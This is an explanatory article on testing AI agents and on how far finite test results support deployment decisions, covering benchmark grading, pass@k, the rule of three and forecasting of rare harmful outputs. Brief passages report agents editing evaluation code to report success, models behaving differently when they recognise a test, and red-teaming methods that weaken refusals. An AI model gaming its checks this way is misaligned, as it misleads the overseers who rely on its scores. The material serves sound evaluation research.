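# Testing AI systems across varied scenarios: what the results can establish

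## How an AI agent is tested and scored

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a booking database, so it can carry out a task over many steps. The usual test is to give it tasks with known right answers and count how many it completes. Researchers call a published set of such tasks a benchmark. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Ready For General Agents?*, a benchmark needs a list of tasks, a way to measure whether the agent achieved each one, and an environment for the agent to act in, such as a website, a file system or a simulated shop.

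An airline might test an agent on fifty invented customers to predict how it will handle real ones, whose requests nobody wrote in advance. The accuracy of that prediction depends on details of the test that rarely appear with the score, so it helps to go through one attempt in detail.

### A refund request, start to finish

τ-bench ("tau-bench") is a benchmark for customer service agents from the company Sierra. Its successor, which Barres, Dong and colleagues describe in *τ²-Bench* (2025), includes 50 airline tasks. The environment is a mock booking database with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has twelve tools, six for reading the database and six for changing it. One task in one environment under stated conditions is a scenario, and one attempt at it by an agent is a run.

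Two language models take part in each run. One acts as the agent, with instructions to help the customer, follow the airline's written policy, and in each turn either send a message or call a tool, but not both. The other plays the customer, with instructions that describe why the customer is calling and what the customer knows. It must give out details only when the agent asks and must not invent anything.

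A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or sometimes the harness, supplies the instructions and the conversation so far, turns the model's output into real tool calls, and feeds the results back in. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out.

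Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) reproduce one airline run, up to the agent's decisive action, in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. The customer asks to cancel a flight booked by mistake earlier that day and receive a full refund. The agent asks for a user ID and a reservation number, which the customer supplies. When the agent asks for the reason, the customer repeats that the booking was a mistake and adds that it is only about ten hours old. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before updating the database, so the agent restates the cancellation and the refund and asks for confirmation. The customer confirms, and the agent calls the tool that cancels reservation 3RK2T9.

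Eight messages lead up to that one tool call, but the agent never looked up the reservation. It took the customer's word that the booking was ten hours old. The conversation could have been the same if the booking had been two days old.

*MemComposer* (2026) includes a run in which a customer asks for a refund, confirms, and gets a cancellation. The tool's reply lists a charge of $104 and a refund of $104. The review printed with the run counts the cancellation as an error because the customer's reason was a change of plan, which the insurance did not cover, so the agent should have refused.

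In τ²-bench, the simulated customer can end the run by producing a stop signal once its goal is met. It has two other signals, one for a transfer to another agent and one for a conversation that has gone beyond what its instructions cover. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists four stop conditions across benchmarks: the agent's own judgement that it has finished, a step limit, a time limit and a cost limit. The run record is the stored sequence of everything the agent received, did and produced, and is also called a log, trace, transcript or trajectory.

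A grader, which can be a program, another language model or a person, then decides whether the run succeeded. τ-bench uses a program that checks two conditions, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026). The final database must be identical to the one the correct actions would have produced, and the agent's messages must contain the information the task calls for, which the program checks by searching for the expected strings. For the refund, the program only checks whether the right reservation is cancelled and the rest of the database is unchanged. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent asked for confirmation or checked the booking date.

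A different grader would mark the same conversation differently. Anthropic's guide gives an example of a refund request graded on several checks: the ticket must be closed and the refund processed, the agent must have verified the customer's identity, the refund may not exceed $100, the conversation may not run past ten turns, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. A $104 refund would fail on the amount alone. In a published score, "success" means passing that benchmark's checks, and the grading can be faulty. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks.

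The simulated customer can also spoil a run. Annotators working for Barres and colleagues read 100 airline conversations and found mistakes by the simulated customer in 47 of them. In 13, the mistake made the task impossible to complete. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out more generally that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken test set-up rather than from the agent's lack of ability.

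### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Testers therefore repeat each task. Here is an invented result for four airline tasks with three attempts each:

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a mistaken booking | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
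| Move a flight to the next day | pass | fail | pass | 2 of 3 |
| Add a bag and pay by voucher | fail | pass | fail | 1 of 3 |
| Rebook a family of five | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 3 |

The success rate is the share of all runs that passed, 6 of 12, or 50%.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. In the table, three of the four tasks have at least one pass in three attempts, so pass@3 is 75%. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Only the first task has three passes, so pass^3 is 25%.

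For values of k below the number of attempts, the calculation goes through every possible selection of k attempts. If an agent passed c of n attempts at a task, the share of selections in which all k passed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of c. The share with at least one pass is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Take k = 2 and the second task. Its three attempts form three pairs. One pair consists of two passes, and all three pairs contain at least one. Doing this for every task and averaging gives:

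- pass^2 = (1 + 1/3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 33%
- pass@2 = (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 0) / 4 = 67%

At k = 1, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed) both equal the plain success rate. As k increases, pass@k rises to 67% and then 75% on the same runs, while pass^k falls to 33% and then 25%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good answer among several is enough, such as a programmer's assistant that proposes alternatives, and pass^k where customers expect the same treatment every time.

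If an agent has a fixed 75% chance of passing a task on each attempt, it passes three in a row with probability 0.75³, about 42%. This calculation doesn't work for the average pass rate of a whole benchmark, because tasks differ in difficulty. Cubing the 50% above gives 12.5%, half the true pass^3. For the same reason, extra attempts need not push pass@k towards 100%. If the agent can never rebook a family, pass@k stays at or below 75% however many attempts it gets. Three failures don't prove the task is impossible for the agent, because an agent with a one-in-five chance of success would fail three times in a row about half the time.

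Test results also show that an agent can pass a task once without passing it consistently. Barres and colleagues ran every task four times with the model's randomness setting at zero. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed 56% of airline tasks and 74% of retail tasks on a single attempt. All four models tested still scored lower when they had to pass a task more times in a row.

### The ways a run can end

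All these measures start from marking each run as a pass or a fail, but runs can end in more than two ways. The table below lists the main ones, using the refund case and a grader that only compares databases.

| Ending | In the refund case | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The agent cancels the right reservation and the refund goes through | Pass |
| Wrong result | The agent cancels another booking, or one the policy protects | Fail |
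| Harmful side effect | The agent does the job and also alters something else, or promises money the policy does not allow | Fail if the database changed, otherwise pass |
| Refusal | The agent declines a refund that is due | Fail |
| Early stop | The agent declares the matter settled before it has cancelled anything | Fail |
| Endless loop | The agent keeps asking for the same reservation number | Fail, once a limit ends the run |
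| Deadlock | A booking agent waits for a refund agent's approval, while the refund agent waits for the cancellation | Fail, once a limit ends the run |
| Time or cost limit | The agent is still making progress when its allowance runs out | Fail |

Deadlock occurs when two or more agents each wait for something another holds, so none can proceed. The final score doesn't distinguish deadlock from a loop or slow progress, since each appears only as a run that hit a limit.

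Two agents can both score 50% even if one fails only through needless refusals and the other only through wrongful cancellations. Kirgis and colleagues give a starker example from programming, where one agent fails through a small syntax error and another by deleting an entire branch of the code. For predicting behaviour, a breakdown of how the runs ended is often more useful than the overall score. Runs that hit a time limit may well succeed with a larger allowance, but more time won't help an agent that misreads a refund policy.

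Runs that pass can also contain errors by the agent. In a second *MemComposer* case, a customer wanted to cancel a flight that clashed with a best friend's birthday. The agent left the reservation unchanged, so the database matched the expected one, as it would have if the agent had done nothing. But the agent had repeatedly offered compensation that the policy gave no grounds for, and the audit labels the run a fake pass. A run can also be wrongly marked as a failure. Anthropic reports that on a τ²-bench flight-booking task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

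### From a score to a decision

A score records how an agent performed on past runs. Someone who deploys the agent because of its score makes three further inferences. They infer that the agent has an ability, such as handling refunds, then that this ability will be useful in a new setting, such as their own company, and finally that the agent will be safe to use there. Kirgis and colleagues describe much the same chain, except that they infer usefulness and safety separately, each from ability. Inferring safety after usefulness suits a deployment decision better, because how much damage an agent can do depends on where people use it.

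The first link concerns internal validity, or whether a score reflects the ability the testers want to measure. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases where scores were too high because agents found the answers online or changed the evaluation code to report success. They also collect cases where scores were too low because the scaffold lacked a needed tool or the scoring rule was too strict.

External validity, the second link, is whether a test result holds in the setting where people will use the system. Simulated customers are a weak point. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins for human users in tests of this kind, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures differences in behaviour between human and simulated customers, using 165 τ-bench tasks.

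Even a faithful simulation may contain a different mix of requests from real use. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer is told to push for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in on these tasks. Thirteen tasks are too few to establish an exact ratio. But customers quickly learn when insisting works, so a real service desk could easily see more of this behaviour than the benchmark contains, and the two agents would then no longer look equal. A difference between the mix of inputs in a test and the mix in use is called distribution shift.

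Whether a problem concerns internal or external validity depends on what the benchmark is claimed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a tight budget that halts an agent partway through a simulated cyberattack. If the benchmark is supposed to measure general skill at such attacks, the budget makes the measurement invalid, which is an internal problem. If it is supposed to measure this model with this scaffold on this budget, the measurement is valid, but it may not carry over to an attacker with more money.

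Safety requires more than usefulness, because a few bad runs can outweigh many good ones. Documented failures include agents that charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. An agent that did this once in a thousand conversations could be very useful on average, and a test of fifty tasks would probably miss the problem.

No test covers every situation, so applying a test result to a new case always requires an inference. The ICLR blog post also argues that the field does not yet measure how well agents adapt to varied settings they have not met before. Suppose a real customer who booked thirty hours ago claims it was ten and asks for a refund. The agent in the run above would have a cancellation tool and a polite script, but that one record shows no habit of checking the booking date. A benchmark score can help the airline predict how the agent would handle this customer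 only if certain conditions hold for the tasks, the runs, the grader and the agent.

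## What a finite number of test runs can prove

Suppose the airline tests its agent on 100 scenarios and the agent passes every one. A second agent differs only in one line of its scaffold, which tells it to approve every refund request unless the reservation number is one of the 100 used in the test. The two agents behave identically in the test, but once deployed, the first follows the refund policy and the second pays everyone who asks. The airline can't tell from the test results which agent it has.

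This trick works against any finite test, however large, because a rule can always name the tested cases and prescribe something else for the rest. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) calls the general problem non-identifiability. If two accounts of a system agree on everything anyone has observed but disagree on the matter of interest, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. Deciding takes a different kind of evidence, such as the scaffold's code, or an assumption that excludes one of the accounts. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to state and justify such assumptions.

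Nobody would write that line on purpose, but milder cases are easy to find. An agent that checks the booking date and one that takes the customer's word for it score the same in every scenario where the customer tells the truth.

Testers rely most on the assumption of random sampling, which means that the tested scenarios are a random draw from the pool that future cases will come from, and that nobody fitted the agent to the draw. This rules out an agent built with a list of the test scenarios, because its makers would have needed to know the draw in advance. Under the same assumption, an agent that misbehaves on a large part of the pool will almost surely misbehave somewhere in the test. Engineers of physical structures can also use one hard test to cover many easier cases, since a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High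 Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and testers usually can't cover the other cases by increasing a single kind of stress.

### What one success or one failure settles

Some conclusions require much less extrapolation than others. One pass proves that an agent can do a task under the tested conditions, provided the pass didn't come from a grading error, cheating or a lucky guess. Similarly, one failure that testers can reproduce proves that the failure is possible. Neither result shows how often the agent will succeed or fail.

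A failed run doesn't prove that an agent can't do a task. An agent that fails to rebook a family of five may be unable to do it, or it may have needed another tool, clearer instructions or more attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the difference between positive and negative results in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. If a procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced harmful output is about 100 times as likely from a model that can produce such outputs as from one that can't. If the output is rare, finding nothing is almost equally likely with either model, so it barely changes the odds that the model can produce it.

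Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how misleading a few attempts can be. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training, without using any trick to get around that training. When each model answered once, always choosing its most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers per request at an ordinary randomness setting, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 1.6% to 64%, so the single-answer test had also missed a difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

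A given failure is often possible in good and bad systems alike, so making a decision about a system usually requires knowing how often the failure happens.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that an agent fails on a run. It passes one run with probability 1 − p and n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long series of passes would be a surprise. To find the largest p that remains compatible with a clean result, take the value at which the clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

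(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. After n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For n = 100, the rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, and the exact equation gives 2.95%. An agent that fails in 3% of cases would pass all 100 runs about 4.8% of the time. An agent that fails in 1% of cases would do so 37% of the time, so a clean result over 100 runs is weak evidence against a 1% failure rate. A single failure in the 100 runs raises the upper bound to about 4.7%.

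Fifty runs would have a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) of missing the once-in-a-thousand overpayment from the first section. The airline would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The rule comes from medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues brought it to the attention of surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the formula for more than 30 patients, because the approximation is too rough with fewer.

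The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, the test would have shown at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that this agent has a 95% chance of being below 3%. That claim would need a starting belief about the failure rate, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior and update with the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for this approach and for putting real knowledge into the prior. Priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers when a test finds no failures. A cautious upper bound can also mislead when it is used in a further calculation. If the airline's human staff make wrongful refunds in 2% of cases, and the airline treats the 3% bound as the agent's actual rate, it will reject an agent that may well be better than its staff.

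The rule also requires that the grader catch every failure, that the runs be independent, and that they come from the same pool as future cases. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks don't count as 100 independent runs for a claim about new tasks.

### The precedent of aircraft software

In the early 1990s, people who certified flight software faced an extreme form of this problem. A common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

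Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software whose permitted probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. That limit means an average of ten billion hours between failures, so running one copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years, and a single observed failure gives only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

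Programs fail less often as programmers remove bugs, and one can fit a curve to the improvement to predict how many repairs a program needs, but finding those bugs can still take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs. However, bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones become ever harder to find, so at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

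Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two will almost never be wrong together. Butler and Finelli show why testing can't confirm independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Under independence, a joint failure should occur on the order of once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still most likely record no joint failure. As with the airline's two agents, the record would look the same in both cases, though the risk differed by a factor of hundreds. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more frequent than independence predicts. An airline that has a second agent check every refund also assumes independence if it multiplies the two error rates.

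Littlewood and Strigini used a Bayesian analysis. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. To conclude that the median time to failure is a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure. Similarly, 100 passed runs give roughly even odds that the next 100 will all pass.

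A strong prior would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on the prior. Someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins. A developer's good track record doesn't justify that belief either. If the developer's methods met the goal in all n earlier products, and one starts from ignorance, the chance that the next product meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. A repair to the product may also introduce a new fault, and only more failure-free running can show that it hasn't. The same applies to an agent whose model or instructions change after the test.

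These results concern extreme requirements and systems that run continuously. Butler and Finelli calculate a much shorter testing time for slow systems. If software receives one input a month in service and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days. Agents are closer to this case, since an airline can run many simulated conversations at once. About 3,000 runs without a wrongful refund would support a claim of at most one per thousand conversations. To support a claim of at most one a year, a service with a million conversations a year would need about three million such runs.

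Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that one can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. The international safety standard IEC 61508 takes a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

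### How far a clean result should move a belief

The rule of three gives an upper bound on a single rate. Kaur instead asks how much a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possibilities. In one, the model is risky and gives a harmful response with probability p. In the other, it is acceptable and does so with probability rp, where r is between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, so the acceptable model gives harmful responses half as often.

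The chance of n clean responses is (1 − p)ⁿ for the risky model and (1 − rp)ⁿ for the acceptable one. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio of the clean result:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds of "risky" against "acceptable" by Λ gives the new odds. A value of 1 means that the test taught nothing, and smaller values favour the acceptable model. If the tester wants Λ to fall to some threshold τ or below, taking logarithms and again replacing ln(1 − p) by −p gives the number of prompts:

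n ≥ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

For p = 1%, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5 (halving the odds that the model is risky), the approximation gives 0.693 / 0.005, or 139 prompts, and the exact formula gives 138. This is a modest gain, since someone who began with even odds would still think there was a one-in-three chance that the model was risky. The table gives Kaur's figures for stronger shifts and rarer harms, all with r = 0.5.

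| Harm rate of the risky model | Clean prompts to cut the odds by 2 | By 10 | By 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on the stakes. If releasing a risky model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be either before testing, then a clean result justifies release only if it cuts the odds that the model is risky by a factor of at least 100.

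Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that a single result can shift the odds on a fixed budget. Solving the formula for the harm rate gives the rarest harm that a budget can usefully test for. With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000, and below it even a perfect result fails to halve the odds. Comparing against a model that never does harm (r = 0) only lowers the floor to about 0.7 in 100,000. For rarer harms, a clean result still gives a rule-of-three bound of 3 in 100,000, but it can't separate the two hypotheses. When harms may be this rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their tests and look for other evidence.

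One reproduced harm proves that the harm is possible, but what it implies about the rate depends on how many harms were expected. Kaur finds that in a 520-prompt test, with a risky rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. The risky model would produce about five harmful responses and the acceptable one between two and three, so seeing only one also favours the acceptable model. At a risky rate of 1 in 1,000, one harm counts against the model and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

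The analysis so far treats the harm rate as a property of the model alone, but it also depends on how hard the testers try. For any test procedure, let q₁ be the chance that it provokes harm from a risky model and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is then [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ, so clean trials are evidence only if the two chances differ. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled attack works on 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is risky by a factor of nine, which would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the attack works on 90% of both, its failure leaves the odds unchanged, yet the headline attack success rate could be 90% in either case.

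To use this, testers need to know q₁ and q₀. They can estimate q₁ by trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. The estimate will be too high if the tested model, unlike the reference model, behaves differently when it recognises a test. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, testers should count them as one trial.

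### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Kaur's floor applies to tests that record only whether each response was harmful. A tester can learn more from the same queries by estimating how likely each one was to produce a harmful response. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will usually pass the test, as will one that it always refuses, but the first can still produce a harmful response. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They use these probabilities from a small test to try to predict the highest one among a much larger number of future queries.

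Their method has five steps.

1. Collect some test queries, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability of each. One way is to sample many answers and count. A cheaper way is to pick one harmful sentence and calculate from the model's own word probabilities how likely it is to write that sentence.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
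3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the shares.
5. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the planned use, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Share of queries at or above this level | Score | Elicitation probability |
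|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will come near a 37% chance of harm, though no query in the test did.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of distribution. One is the Gumbel. Far out in its tail, the logarithm of the share above a given level falls in a straight line as that level rises. The theory doesn't determine which of the three applies here. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training,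 and then checked whether it worked.

The main check used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries from the same set. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so the misses must often have been large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the dangerous direction for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

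The same line can also be used to forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen probability, and how likely at least one harmful answer is when each query gets a single answer. That likelihood can be high even if no single query is very risky, because small chances add up over many queries.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, which is only a proxy for harmful help in general. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries per case, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and checked them for a specific word that indicated harm. When no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing harm but the worst query in use did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice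 questions. The average error was only 0.05 in probability, but answering a multiple-choice question is very different from acting as an agent.

The line is fitted to only ten points, so another sample of test queries can give a noticeably different forecast. The forecasts have also been checked only up to about a thousandfold extrapolation, while large services handle billions of queries. Butler and Finelli's objection to curve-fitting applies here too, since accuracy in the range one can check is little reason to expect accuracy far beyond it.

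Angell and colleagues make the first step more realistic and reduce the number of answers it needs. Estimating a chance of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling would take tens of thousands of answers to a single query. They instead shift the model's internal activity in a direction that weakens its refusals, and draw answers from this unsafe version. Each harmful answer is then weighted by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the unsafe version, so an answer the original is a thousand times less likely to write counts as one thousandth. This is called importance sampling, and it gives the right result on average. It matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, so about 500 were enough for chances near 1 in 10,000. The method works for actual harmful answers, as judged by another model, so testers don't need to choose a specific sentence to test for.

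They also used it to measure how much wording matters. They had a model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For the worst rewording it was 28%, so a tester who tries one phrasing learns very little about the others.

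Angell and colleagues predict the risk of future queries directly from the test results, without fitting an extreme-value curve. If F is the share of test queries whose risk is at or below some level, they estimate the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level as 1 − Fⁿ. They calculated F from 30% of the rewordings and predicted the other 70% well. This task is easier than Jones and colleagues' because the rewordings were split at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The formula also gives zero chance of a query riskier than all those tested, because F equals 1 for any level above the highest tested risk.

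Neither team tested agents on long tasks. Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to longer conversations, but it requires a simulated user, which would have the same weaknesses as the simulated customers in τ-bench. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an airline that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

### When future queries differ from the tested ones

Both forecasts depend on future queries coming from the same pool as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in the pool to later work. If the pool changes, the forecast still describes the old one, and the calculation can't reveal the change because the line fits the ten test points just as well.

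How much this matters depends on the change. If the mix shifts but contains nothing new, and no kind of query is more than five times as common in use as in the test, then the failure rate in use is at most five times the rate in the test pool. The 3% bound from 100 clean runs becomes 15%. In the invented forecast above, 100,000 real queries could be as bad as 500,000 from the test pool. That would raise the worst elicitation probability from 37% to about 49%, so the forecast would be off but still useful.

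The test puts no limit on how often the system fails on kinds of queries that the test never contained. If such queries make up 20% of real use and the 3% bound holds for the other 80%, the overall bound is 0.8 × 3% + 20%, or 22.4%. More runs from the same pool of test queries would reduce the 3% but not the 20%. Kaur states more generally that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

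A test can understate the risk of a failure that some people want, because they will search for it. A customer who learns which phrasing gets a refund will repeat it and share it, so risky wording that made up one in a million test queries may soon appear every day. A test made up of hostile queries, however, will overstate the risk from ordinary customers.

Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, which makes them more like the queries the system will receive but doesn't account for later changes. They also propose continuing to measure after release and refitting the forecast as real queries come in. The airline would then see the highest elicitation probability climb as customers found better phrasings, possibly before the first wrongful refund. It would get no such warning if a customer arrived with a phrasing that worked immediately.

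## Test suites that span many environments

A well-run test of how an agent handles airline refunds supports conclusions about how it will handle more airline refunds. To learn whether the same agent can also reconcile invoices or edit a video, researchers have to test it on those tasks too, so they build suites that span many environments. AgentBench, published in 2023, was an early suite with eight environments, according to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026).

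The number of environments in a suite limits what it can prove about other settings. Suppose the eight environments were a random draw from all the settings where people might use the agent, and the agent worked well in every one. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the agent could still fail in up to 31% of those settings, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. Adding more tasks to the same eight environments wouldn't lower that figure, but success in 200 randomly drawn environments would lower it to about 1.5%. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck) reaches that number of environments by having AI agents convert existing software into test environments. Its benchmark, CUA-World, has more than 10,000 tasks in over 200 applications. But researchers rarely draw environments at random, so how they choose them matters at least as much as how many they choose.

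Running one agent in many environments is also difficult. ICLR Blogposts explains that most benchmarks assume a particular kind of agent. τ-bench needs one that exchanges messages with a customer, while WebArena, a set of mock websites, needs one that clicks and types. Some of τ-bench's instructions, such as the rule that each turn is either a message or a tool call, appear only in its sample agent. Anyone testing a different agent has to write the code to connect it and supply the missing instructions, and a mistake in either can lower the score.

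*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* uses a common interface, EnvTraverse, that keeps the agent's code separate from the description of each environment. The descriptions stay fixed while the agents vary. Each version of the agent runs unchanged in every environment, so nobody can tune it to one environment at a time. In that study, a small change to the prompt improved results across environments.

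### Where the tasks come from

The easiest way to build a suite is to pick software that researchers can copy, reset and grade automatically, and then think up tasks for it. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on self-hosted shopping, forum, code and map sites. A score on such a suite applies to well-known kinds of software and the kinds of tasks researchers think of. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) criticises current benchmarks for relying on popular applications and fairly simple tasks. Language models' training data probably also includes a great deal about popular software, so these scores may be too optimistic for a company that uses obscure software.

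Another method starts from a list of occupations. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, takes tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US economic output, and CUA-World covers all 22 major groups in the official US occupational classification. This guards against leaving out whole fields of paid work, but it doesn't reproduce the mix of tasks that people hand to agents, since workers in a large occupation can still delegate almost nothing.

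Logged requests come closer to that mix. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started with 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. They grouped the requests by meaning and took the 250 largest groups. A language model read 100 requests from each group, judged 233 of the groups coherent, and wrote a short scenario for each of those. Developers then built tasks from the scenarios, inventing the files, emails and calendars that the agent would find. Two people checked every workspace, two senior reviewers had to accept every finished task, and any task rejected more than three times was permanently discarded. The benchmark has 100 tasks.

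ShellBench results therefore apply to common kinds of request from people who already use such assistants and were willing to share their logs. Rare requests fall outside the 250 groups, and each task counts equally in the score, however often people ask for it. Logs also reflect what users think an assistant can do. If people have learned that agents handle tax forms badly, the logs will contain few tax forms. The topics come from real use, but the difficulty does not, because an automated review, which included trial runs by two models, screened each task for difficulty and fairness.

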